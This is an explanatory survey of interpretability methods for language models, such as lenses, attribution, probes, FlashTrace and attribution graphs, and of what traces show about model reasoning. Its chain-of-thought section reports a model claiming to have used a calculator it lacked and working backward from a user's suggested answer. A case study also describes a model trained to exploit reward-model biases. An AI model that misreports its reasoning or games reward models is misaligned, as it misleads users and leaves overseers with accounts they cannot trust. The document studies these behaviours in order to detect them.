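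The J-lens can also miss concepts the model is using. Sonnet 4.5 continued a past-tense passage correctly although "past" never appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked it when the events took place, "past" did appear in the lens for that same passage. The model had used the tense both times, so a word's absence from the readout is weak evidence that the model didn't use the concept. Each readout is also a single token, so a longer word such as "blackmail" shows up only as "black".

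Averaging hides effects that cancel across prompts. Suppose an activation raises the logit for "yes" by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest. Its average effect is zero, even though it changes the logit on every prompt. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow through the layers, stay steady over later tokens and are similar across contexts. A document's topic fits this description better than a word's part of speech does.

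Even a good readout only lists words, without showing how the model used them. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* gives the example of asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The readouts include "spider" and then "eight", but they don't show that the model used "spider" to find "eight". According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the J-lens will probably be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, with many false positives. The same seems true of all three lenses.

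### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution records how much each head, MLP layer or neuron added to the logit of a chosen token. If component $i$ added the vector $\mathbf{o}_i$ to the stream at the final position, its contribution is

$$c_i = \frac{\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{o}_i}{s}$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the token's unembedding vector and $s$ is the saved normalization denominator. To find what favoured "Mary" over "John", researchers use the difference between the two names' unembedding vectors.

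This takes one run and no gradients, but it misses the effects that components have through other components. In the Mary-and-John circuit, the name mover heads would score highly, but the S-inhibition heads, which act through them, could score close to zero.

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, found that direct logit attribution selects circuits that are far too large. They studied a transformer that predicts the formula behind a set of numbers. They ablated each component separately, ranked the components by the effect on the logit, and then restored them in that order to a fully ablated model. For the sine function, restoring the first 50 components brought no improvement, and a faithful circuit needed nearly all of them. A search over combinations found a circuit with 57.

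The result applies less directly than it seems to, because ablating a component also captures its indirect effects, which the formula above leaves out. The model tested wasn't a language model, and even its better circuits made up 40 to 78 percent of it. Still, the usual version of direct logit attribution also scores one component at a time, so it misses joint effects.

### Attention maps

An attention map is a head's attention pattern, saved from the forward pass. It shows where the head drew information from. It takes little computation but can take a lot of storage, because its size grows with the square of the text's length. For Llama 3.1 8B, all the maps for a 10,000-token text would take up about 205 GB at 4 bytes per attention weight.

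A large attention weight can mislead because a token's contribution also depends on the length of the vector the head extracts from it. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1. If the extracted vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5, the contributions have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5, so the token with the smaller weight contributes more than five times as much. The attention map also doesn't explain why the head attended to either token. QK attribution is meant to explain that.

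### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. It learns a direction $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, and its score for a stream $\mathbf{x}$ is $\boldsymbol{\theta}^\top \mathbf{x}$, so each score takes almost no computation or storage. A high score suggests that a concept such as toxicity is present in a form that a linear classifier can detect.

However, the model may never use what the probe detects. Suppose we ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The stream at "Dallas" probably still encodes that the word starts with an uppercase letter, since later layers needn't remove this information, so a probe for uppercase letters could be right every time. But if the later layers that produce "Austin" use only the information about Texas, changing the uppercase signal would change the probe's score but not the answer.

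Experiments have found this gap between what probes detect and what the model uses. Van Breda and Acar trained probes on components inside and outside circuits. The probes scored somewhat higher inside, but they also scored highly outside, and the difference was significant for only one mathematical operator. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, ablating a probe's direction changed the output in three cases, no more than ablating an unrelated token's direction did. The probe also gave false positives on 5 of 20 control prompts.

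### Tracing a graph to a probe

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* introduced concept-targeted attribution, which explains where a probe's score came from. The method builds an attribution graph, but starts the backward trace from the probe's score, $\boldsymbol{\theta}^\top \mathbf{x}^{\ell}$, instead of from a token's logit. It needs a trained cross-layer transcoder, so it takes more compute than a probe alone, but it also shows the connections between features that led to the score.

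Tracing a graph from a probe is useful when a concept doesn't appear in the next token. For example, a model reading a harassment report that quotes a toxic message may continue with the harmless word "removed". A graph traced from a toxicity probe can show how the model recognised the message as toxic, which a graph traced from "removed" may not show.

To compare the two kinds of graph, the researchers removed features from Gemma 2 2B that appeared in only one of them or in both:

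| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The separation is strong for toxicity but much weaker for truthfulness, where most of the score depended on features that the two graphs shared. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the probe-only features left the truthfulness score unchanged. The researchers conclude that representing a concept and producing a token rely on separable mechanisms. But the toxicity result would look the same if the model never used the information that the probe detects. A graph traced to a probe explains the probe's score, but researchers still need to test whether that information affects what the model does.

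### Attribution to input tokens

Token attribution gives each word or token in the prompt a score for its effect on the output. The simplest version removes one token at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer falls. This needs only the text and the output probabilities, but it requires running the model once per token. Other versions use gradients or trace information through the layers. None of these methods records which internal units contributed to the output.

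These methods are slow on long outputs because most of them explain one output token at a time. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that integrated gradients can take more than ten hours on a 5,000-token answer.

Written reasoning causes a second problem. If a model writes "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17" before answering "17", the answer depends most directly on the last step, so the numbers in the original question get little credit, although they determined everything that followed. In a pilot study of one example, Pan and colleagues found that reasoning tokens received about 80 percent of the total score, rising to over 90 percent as the reasoning grew longer. The share of relevant prompt tokens among the top-ranked 10 percent fell from 26 percent to below 10 percent.

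### How FlashTrace handles long reasoning

Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, scores a contribution $\mathbf{z}$ to a vector $\mathbf{y}$ by how much smaller $\mathbf{y}$ would be without it:

$$\text{score}(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{y}) = \max\!\left(0,\; \|\mathbf{y}\|_1 - \|\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{z}\|_1\right)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If $\mathbf{y}$ is (3, 1) and $\mathbf{z}$ is (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2.

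To save time, FlashTrace adds up the vectors for a whole span of output tokens $S$ and scores contributions to the total. A head's contribution from source token $j$ to the span is

$$\sum_{i \in S} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \mathbf{x}_j = \left(\sum_{i \in S} A_{ij}\right) W_O W_V\, \mathbf{x}_j$$

The term that takes the most compute, $W_O W_V\,\mathbf{x}_j$, doesn't depend on the output token, so the method computes it once per source token. It needs to sum only the attention weights over the span.

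FlashTrace then passes credit back through the reasoning:

1. Attribute the final answer to the prompt and the reasoning.
2. Treat the reasoning as a new target, weighting each token by its score from step 1.
3. Attribute that target to the earlier text.
4. Multiply the prompt's new scores by the share of credit that the reasoning received in step 1, and add them to its original scores.

If step 1 gives 20 percent of the credit to the prompt and 80 percent to the reasoning, and step 3 gives half of its credit to the prompt, the prompt's total becomes 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. Researchers can repeat steps 2 to 4, but Pan and colleagues did them only once in their main tests.

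On a 5,000-token output, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest older method in the comparison took over 38 minutes. The headline speedup of more than 130 times comes from this test and applies only to very long outputs. On questions with 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and the same older method took 12.7. Another method, AttnLRP, took 2.6 seconds but was much less accurate.

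Accuracy also depended on the task. The table shows the percentage of relevant prompt tokens that each method ranked in its top 10 percent, on prompts of 1,024 tokens:

| Task | FlashTrace | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| Find two facts in unrelated text | 48.3 | 47.1 |
| Find eight facts in unrelated text | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Follow a chain of ten variables | 51.4 | 17.3 |
| Answer questions from several paragraphs | 38.4 | 33.5 |

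Passing credit back through the reasoning seems to have helped little. Pan and colleagues removed the top-ranked tokens from questions that needed several steps and measured the average probability of the original output, where lower is better. FlashTrace scored 0.128 with one round of steps 2 to 4 and 0.127 without any. At least on this test, most of its advantage must come from something else, probably from treating the output as a span.

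Summing over a span also loses detail. Vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel, and evidence spread over many tokens may leave none of them with a high score. Formatting tokens sometimes get too much credit. Pan and colleagues recommend treating the scores as a rough guide in such cases. They also suggest finding the important passages in a long text with FlashTrace, then tracing features within those passages, which would avoid computing a graph for the whole text.

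### Comparing the methods

In the table, "activations" includes attention weights, and the passes listed do not include any earlier training or fitting. The row for neuron circuits follows Arora and colleagues.

| Method | Access needed | Passes per prompt | Units recorded | Links between units | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | transcoders, activations, gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward per target | features, errors, tokens, logits | yes | why heads attend where they do |
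| Concept-targeted attribution | the same, plus a probe | 1 forward, 1 backward per target | the same, with a probe score as output | yes | whether the model uses the concept |
| QK attribution | trained features, activations | 1 forward | pairs of features | within attention | effects of position |
| Neuron circuit | activations, gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward, then 1 backward per target for links | neurons | yes | neurons dropped early |
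| Activation patching | activations | 1 forward per unit | any | only if patching connections | backup components |
| Attribution patching | activations, gradients | 2 forward, 1 backward | any | only in the edge version | responses that bend |
| Integrated gradients | activations, gradients | about 5 backward or more | any | only in the edge version | sharp bends between steps |
| HVP correction | activations, gradients | about 2 backward per step | any | no | kinks and joint effects |
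| Guided-AP | activations, gradients | attribution patching plus hundreds of patches per layer | heads, neurons | no | errors that differ in sign |
| RelP | activations, gradients | 1 or 2 forward, 1 backward | any | only in the edge version | changes in attention |
| GIM | activations, gradients | 2 forward, 1 backward | heads, MLP layers | yes | effects of single heads |
| Logit lens | activations | 1 forward | output tokens by layer | no | early layers |
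| Tuned lens | activations, trained maps | 1 forward | output tokens by layer | no | intermediate steps |
| J-lens | activations, fitted matrices | 1 forward | output tokens by layer | no | concepts without a one-token name |
| Direct logit attribution | activations | 1 forward | heads, MLP layers, neurons | no | indirect effects |
| Attention map | activations | 1 forward | pairs of positions | between positions | what the head moved |
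| Linear probe | activations, labelled examples | 1 forward | one chosen concept | no | whether the model uses it |
| Token removal | text, output probabilities | 1 forward per token | input tokens | no | everything inside the model |
| FlashTrace | activations | 1 forward, plus a similar cost per round | input tokens | no | evidence spread over many tokens |

A saved record should include the method and settings used to make it, because a different choice can lead to a different conclusion. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether J-lens readouts could predict a model's behavior, using several word lists, including one that Gurnee and colleagues had used. Nobody could interpret a log entry of "J-lens: nothing found" without knowing which list was used. In van Breda and Acar's study, the circuit for logarithms had 47 to 84 components, depending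 on how they ablated the rest of the model and measured performance.

The record should describe how the readout was computed as well as name the method, because "direct logit attribution" can mean either a dot product with the unembedding or a series of ablations. It should also give the exact model version, the layers and positions, any cut-offs, the replacement values for ablations, and the text used to fit a lens or train a probe. For a J-lens, it should specify whether the derivatives run to the last layer or the one before it, and whether attention was held fixed, because Gurnee and colleagues tried both options for each.

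## What a trace can establish about a model's reasoning

A trace can support several claims about how a model reached its answer, and some of them need far more evidence than others. The table lists them from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A unit was active | one run of the model |
| It contributed to the answer in the local replacement model | a path to the output in an attribution graph |
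| Changing it changes the answer | an intervention in the original model |
| The model uses this mechanism on this prompt | interventions on each step, with effects predicted in advance, that also rule out other explanations |
| The model uses this mechanism generally | the same tests on many varied prompts |
| Nothing else mattered | negligible error nodes, an account of attention and inactive features, and the same answer after ablating everything outside the circuit |

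It is easy to slip from one claim to a stronger one. An example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a collection of Anthropic case studies. One study examined a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One such bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

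Features for reward-model biases were active, but the main one was active in all 100 test conversations, whatever the topic, so its activity explains little. In the graph, the bias features contributed only weakly, and stronger paths led from ordinary cooking features to "chocolate". This suggests that training had taught the model to associate chocolate with recipes in general. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so a researcher who saw only that intervention might conclude that they were the main cause.

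### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might find the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both a path through Texas features and direct edges from Dallas features to Austin features.

Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any intervention. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features weakened and the Texas features hardly changed. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

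When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the two-step route. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect "Sacramento", so the result supports the claim that the model uses the state to find the capital. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came from that link, which Lindsey and colleagues believe operates alongside the two steps. Swaps that replaced Texas with a place that isn't a US state also needed stronger interventions.

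These tests cover one sentence in one model. The broader tests described earlier, with cities in 49 other states and with a single neuron on 50 questions, suggest that similar mechanisms operate generally in two open models.

### The model's account of 36 + 59

The graph for "36+59=" has the separate magnitude and last-digit paths described earlier. The magnitude path first uses features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, then features for a sum near 92. The last-digit path uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

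When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced the "95" in this conversation and found the same features as for the bare sum. Lindsey and colleagues point out that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in their training text, and learn to do arithmetic through a separate process.

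The trace is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the method taught in school than it is for every detail of the alternative. Interventions by Ameisen and colleagues support the claim that the two paths are separate, but the lookup features may come from the transcoder rather than the model.

Some evidence also suggests that the model uses the last-digit feature more widely. The feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. This changed prediction is stronger evidence than activity alone. The examples show that the model reuses the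 feature, but they don't show how often it adds this way, because the researchers found the texts by looking for places where the feature was active.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break before the second line, and the graph connected them to the final word. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

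Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line ending in "habit". Suppressing both planned words and adding a feature for "green" changed the final word only at the line break, and not at the other tokens tested. The "rabbit" features also affected earlier words. They contributed to "like", which introduced the comparison, and suppressing them led the model to a wording that suited "habit". These results rule out the simpler explanation that the features were active at the line break but had no effect on what followed.

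To test how general this was, the researchers added features for planned words to 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time. Such features can therefore usually control how a line ends, but the result doesn't show how often the model plans its lines. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

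All three cases come from a selected set. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they call that figure hard to quantify. Even in the successful cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Finding a hidden goal that affects an answer is important, but a graph without one is weak evidence that the model is safe, because, as Lindsey and colleagues warn, their method could easily miss the relevant computation.

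### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen used whole datasets to test whether five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, plan ahead. They argue that reading a future word from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model planned it. If a model always outputs the even numbers in order, starting from 0, a probe could predict many of its future tokens even though the task requires no planning.

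One definition of planning requires an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions. For forward planning, the representation must cause the model to output that word later than the next token. For backward planning, it must also cause the model to write earlier words that make the planned word fit. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas", already represents "Austin", and continues with "is Austin". If removing the representation prevents "Austin", as it might, the example meets the first condition. It would probably fail the second, because the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

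The main test used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a". Larger models did better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. In that model's graphs, features for "accountant" led to features that promote "a" or "an", which led to the output "an".

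Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five on prompts where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, and intervening on random features did not have this effect. On prompts that needed "a", the interventions changed almost nothing, probably because the models choose "a" by default.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. When they froze all other features so that only direct effects remained, the interventions had much less effect. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but this explanation works less well for another task on which larger models succeeded. In that task, the model has to write "is" after "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" because the number that follows is 1.

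The models did less planning in rhyming couplets. The researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with its normal success rate of about 60 percent. To test backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines the model wrote before and after the change, then steered it towards the new rhyme and let it finish both. It succeeded about equally often with either line, so the line written after the change had not prepared for the new rhyme any better. The larger models sometimes planned a short phrase, such as "in the night", but seldom a whole line. On this evidence, the Qwen3 models met both conditions on the simple grammar tasks, though only the 14-billion-parameter model did so reliably, and they mostly met just the first in couplets.

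### Comparing circuits with written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples from Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as it had written. In another, it needed the cosine of 23423 and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

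In the third example, the model had to multiply a cosine by 5 to get the final answer, which the user suggested was 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Suppressing the features for this division made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to match, while its answer for the square root stayed correct regardless of the suggestion. However, the researchers already suspected what they would find, and the graph couldn't show why the model attended to the suggestion.

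Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to automate this kind of check. Their method, CIE-Scorer, appeared in May 2026 and works as follows:

1. In each sentence of reasoning, find tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence or the model's next predictions.
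2. Trace a small circuit from the last of these tokens, with only the selected tokens as sources.
3. Use a neural network to turn each circuit into a vector, and link the vectors into an "internal" graph of the whole explanation.
4. Build an "external" graph in the same way from the model's average activations on each sentence.
5. Measure the distance between the two graphs, and label the explanation unfaithful if the distance is above a threshold.

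The distance combines differences between matched sentences with differences in how the sentences are connected. On explanations from Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers compared the method with 11 others. Among these were tests that alter the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes, a language model acting as a judge, and CRV, an earlier circuit method. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms:

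| Questions | Accuracy: CIE-Scorer | Accuracy: best other | F1: CIE-Scorer | F1: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0 | 57.5 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0 | 68.0 | 71.5 | 67.3 |
| Algebra | 77.0 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| Biomedicine | 78.0 | 70.2 | 79.7 | 76.2 |

CIE-Scorer had the best result in every column, but it led in F1 by only 1.4 to 4.2 points. It traced 62 to 69 percent fewer tokens than CRV, which ran out of memory on the logic and biomedical questions. Training on one subject often gave poor results on another when algebra was involved.

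The correct labels behind these scores come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by an overlapping team. The project took as its premise that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning, so two experts read each explanation for visible signs of unfaithfulness, most often a skipped step. They agreed closely after discussing difficult cases and discarding those they couldn't resolve, but this shows only that they judged the text consistently. Haiku's account of 36 + 59 skips no step and reaches the right answer, so a reader would have no visible reason to call it unfaithful.

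CIE-Scorer was also trained on these labels, to reduce the distance for explanations that the experts had called faithful and increase it for the others. The smaller distances for faithful explanations are therefore expected, and they do not show that the circuits revealed what the model was really doing. The researchers tested five reduced versions of the method, but none removed the circuits altogether and tested the sentence activations alone. A better test would use cases where an experiment has established the cause of the answer, as when Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggestion.

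### One token and a long answer

An attribution graph explains one token. When a model writes out its reasoning, the graph for a later token can show how the model used a result it had already written, but not how it found that result. Token attribution has the same problem. To explain a long answer, researchers would have to trace every important earlier token and establish how the results depend on one another.

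*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) narrows the problem to what changes when developers fine-tune a base model into a reasoning model. A transcoder adapter keeps each MLP from the base model and adds sparse features that reproduce the difference between it and the fine-tuned MLP. This takes only 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for a typical transcoder of the whole MLP. The resulting model can write thousands of coherent tokens, so researchers can test interventions on complete answers.

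One graph comes from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model working on a competition problem. After about 1,100 tokens, the model had correctly found the answer, 70, but its most likely next token was "Wait". The main contributors to "Wait" were features that promote hesitation words. These depended partly on "template" features, which are active on the formatting around the prompt. The "70" made no meaningful contribution, and no adapter feature seemed to check the answer.

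To see whether the same mechanism operated elsewhere, the researchers identified 5,623 features of these two kinds, about 2.5 percent of the adapter's total. They then counted how often the model wrote "wait" in new answers:

| Adapter features in use | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All | 5.5 |
| All except hesitation and template features | 0.5 |
| Template features only | 0.2 |
| Hesitation features only | 1.5 |
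| Hesitation and template features only | 5.5 |

Removing both kinds of features roughly halved the length of the answers. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26 to 20 percent on the fourth. Suppressing these features in the reasoning model itself also shortened its answers, though accuracy fell slightly more. Removing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect than removing the selected ones.

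These experiments support a general claim about one habit in one model. They don't explain how the model solved the problem or show that "Wait" is an empty habit, because the base model's MLPs might already contain a checking process that the adapter would not reveal. The adapters also don't explain the changes to attention.

### Several circuits for one behavior

Even if a circuit passes every test, another might too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

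A network could build XOR from simpler steps in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then accept either. The two methods always give the same output, but their intermediate steps differ.

The researchers tried two candidate algorithms on the network. For each, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the matching change in the neurons, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each at several places in it. They also searched in the other direction, starting from parts of the network that could compute XOR alone. They found many such circuits, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit.

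The problem may be less severe in large language models, but they do contain redundant parts, such as the backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term overdetermination for behaviors that several mechanisms could each produce alone. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always help, because two can be equally simple. More varied interventions can sometimes distinguish between them. In the Dallas case, if the model used both routes, suppressing the Texas features would weaken either explanation, but only the two-step explanation predicts "Sacramento" after the swap.

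### Plausible findings in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, about 50 of 1,000 inactive regions will appear to respond.

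The paper repeats this with a language model whose weights are random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The correlations would probably disappear after a correction for the number of tests. The probe's result is harder to correct for, because even a random network preserves information about the words it receives. The paper also cites studies in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal tests gave plausible explanations of random networks. Attribution graphs aren't among these examples, but the transcoders they use are similar enough to sparse autoencoders that the same check seems worthwhile.

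To prevent such mistakes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first decide which questions it should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. The expected error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[ D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big) \right]$$

Here $q$ is a question such as "What would the model output if this feature were off?", $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the result from the real network, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's prediction, and $D$ measures the difference between the two. If several incompatible explanations have the same lowest error, researchers should report all of them.

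Researchers should also run the method on alternatives to the network they are studying. A copy with random weights can show whether a finding depends on training. Randomizing a single block or using a partly trained model can show where the effect comes from or when it appeared. A few copies are enough. If the real network were no different from 20 random ones, it would outscore all of them with a probability of 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent.

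Beating a random network is a low standard. It would show that Haiku's training matters to the Dallas answer, which nobody doubts, but not whether the model finds the state first. Testing that requires a comparison with a rival explanation that makes a different prediction. Hanna and Ameisen tested such an explanation when they checked whether "accountant" features could promote "an" directly.

### From one prompt to many

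A graph for one prompt isn't enough to show that a mechanism is general. The virtual weights described earlier are the same on every prompt, but many of them are only interference between features that share the residual stream. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports clear examples of interference weights in a trained one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to add "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any output points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make the model's predictions worse.

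The researchers distinguished a weight's size from its *effectiveness*, which estimates how much it changes the output probabilities:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit on text $x$, and $\operatorname{Var}_p$ is the variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. If a weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5, its effectiveness on that text is 0.5. If the token's probability is 0.0001, the effectiveness is about 0.0002. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is large but has little effect because the model almost never gives "utions" much probability.

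A weight's *helpfulness* is how much the prediction loss rises when researchers remove it. The most effective weights were nearly always helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. Size alone was a poor guide to helpfulness. The largest weights were helpful for a feature that responds to Chinese text but misleading for "IN".

The method gives every pair of units a separate connection, or virtual weight, for a total of about 331 million. Removing the least effective 70 percent raised the loss by only about 0.01. But even after the researchers removed 85 percent, almost 50 million remained, roughly 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking the weights would help much, and think researchers need a better set of units.
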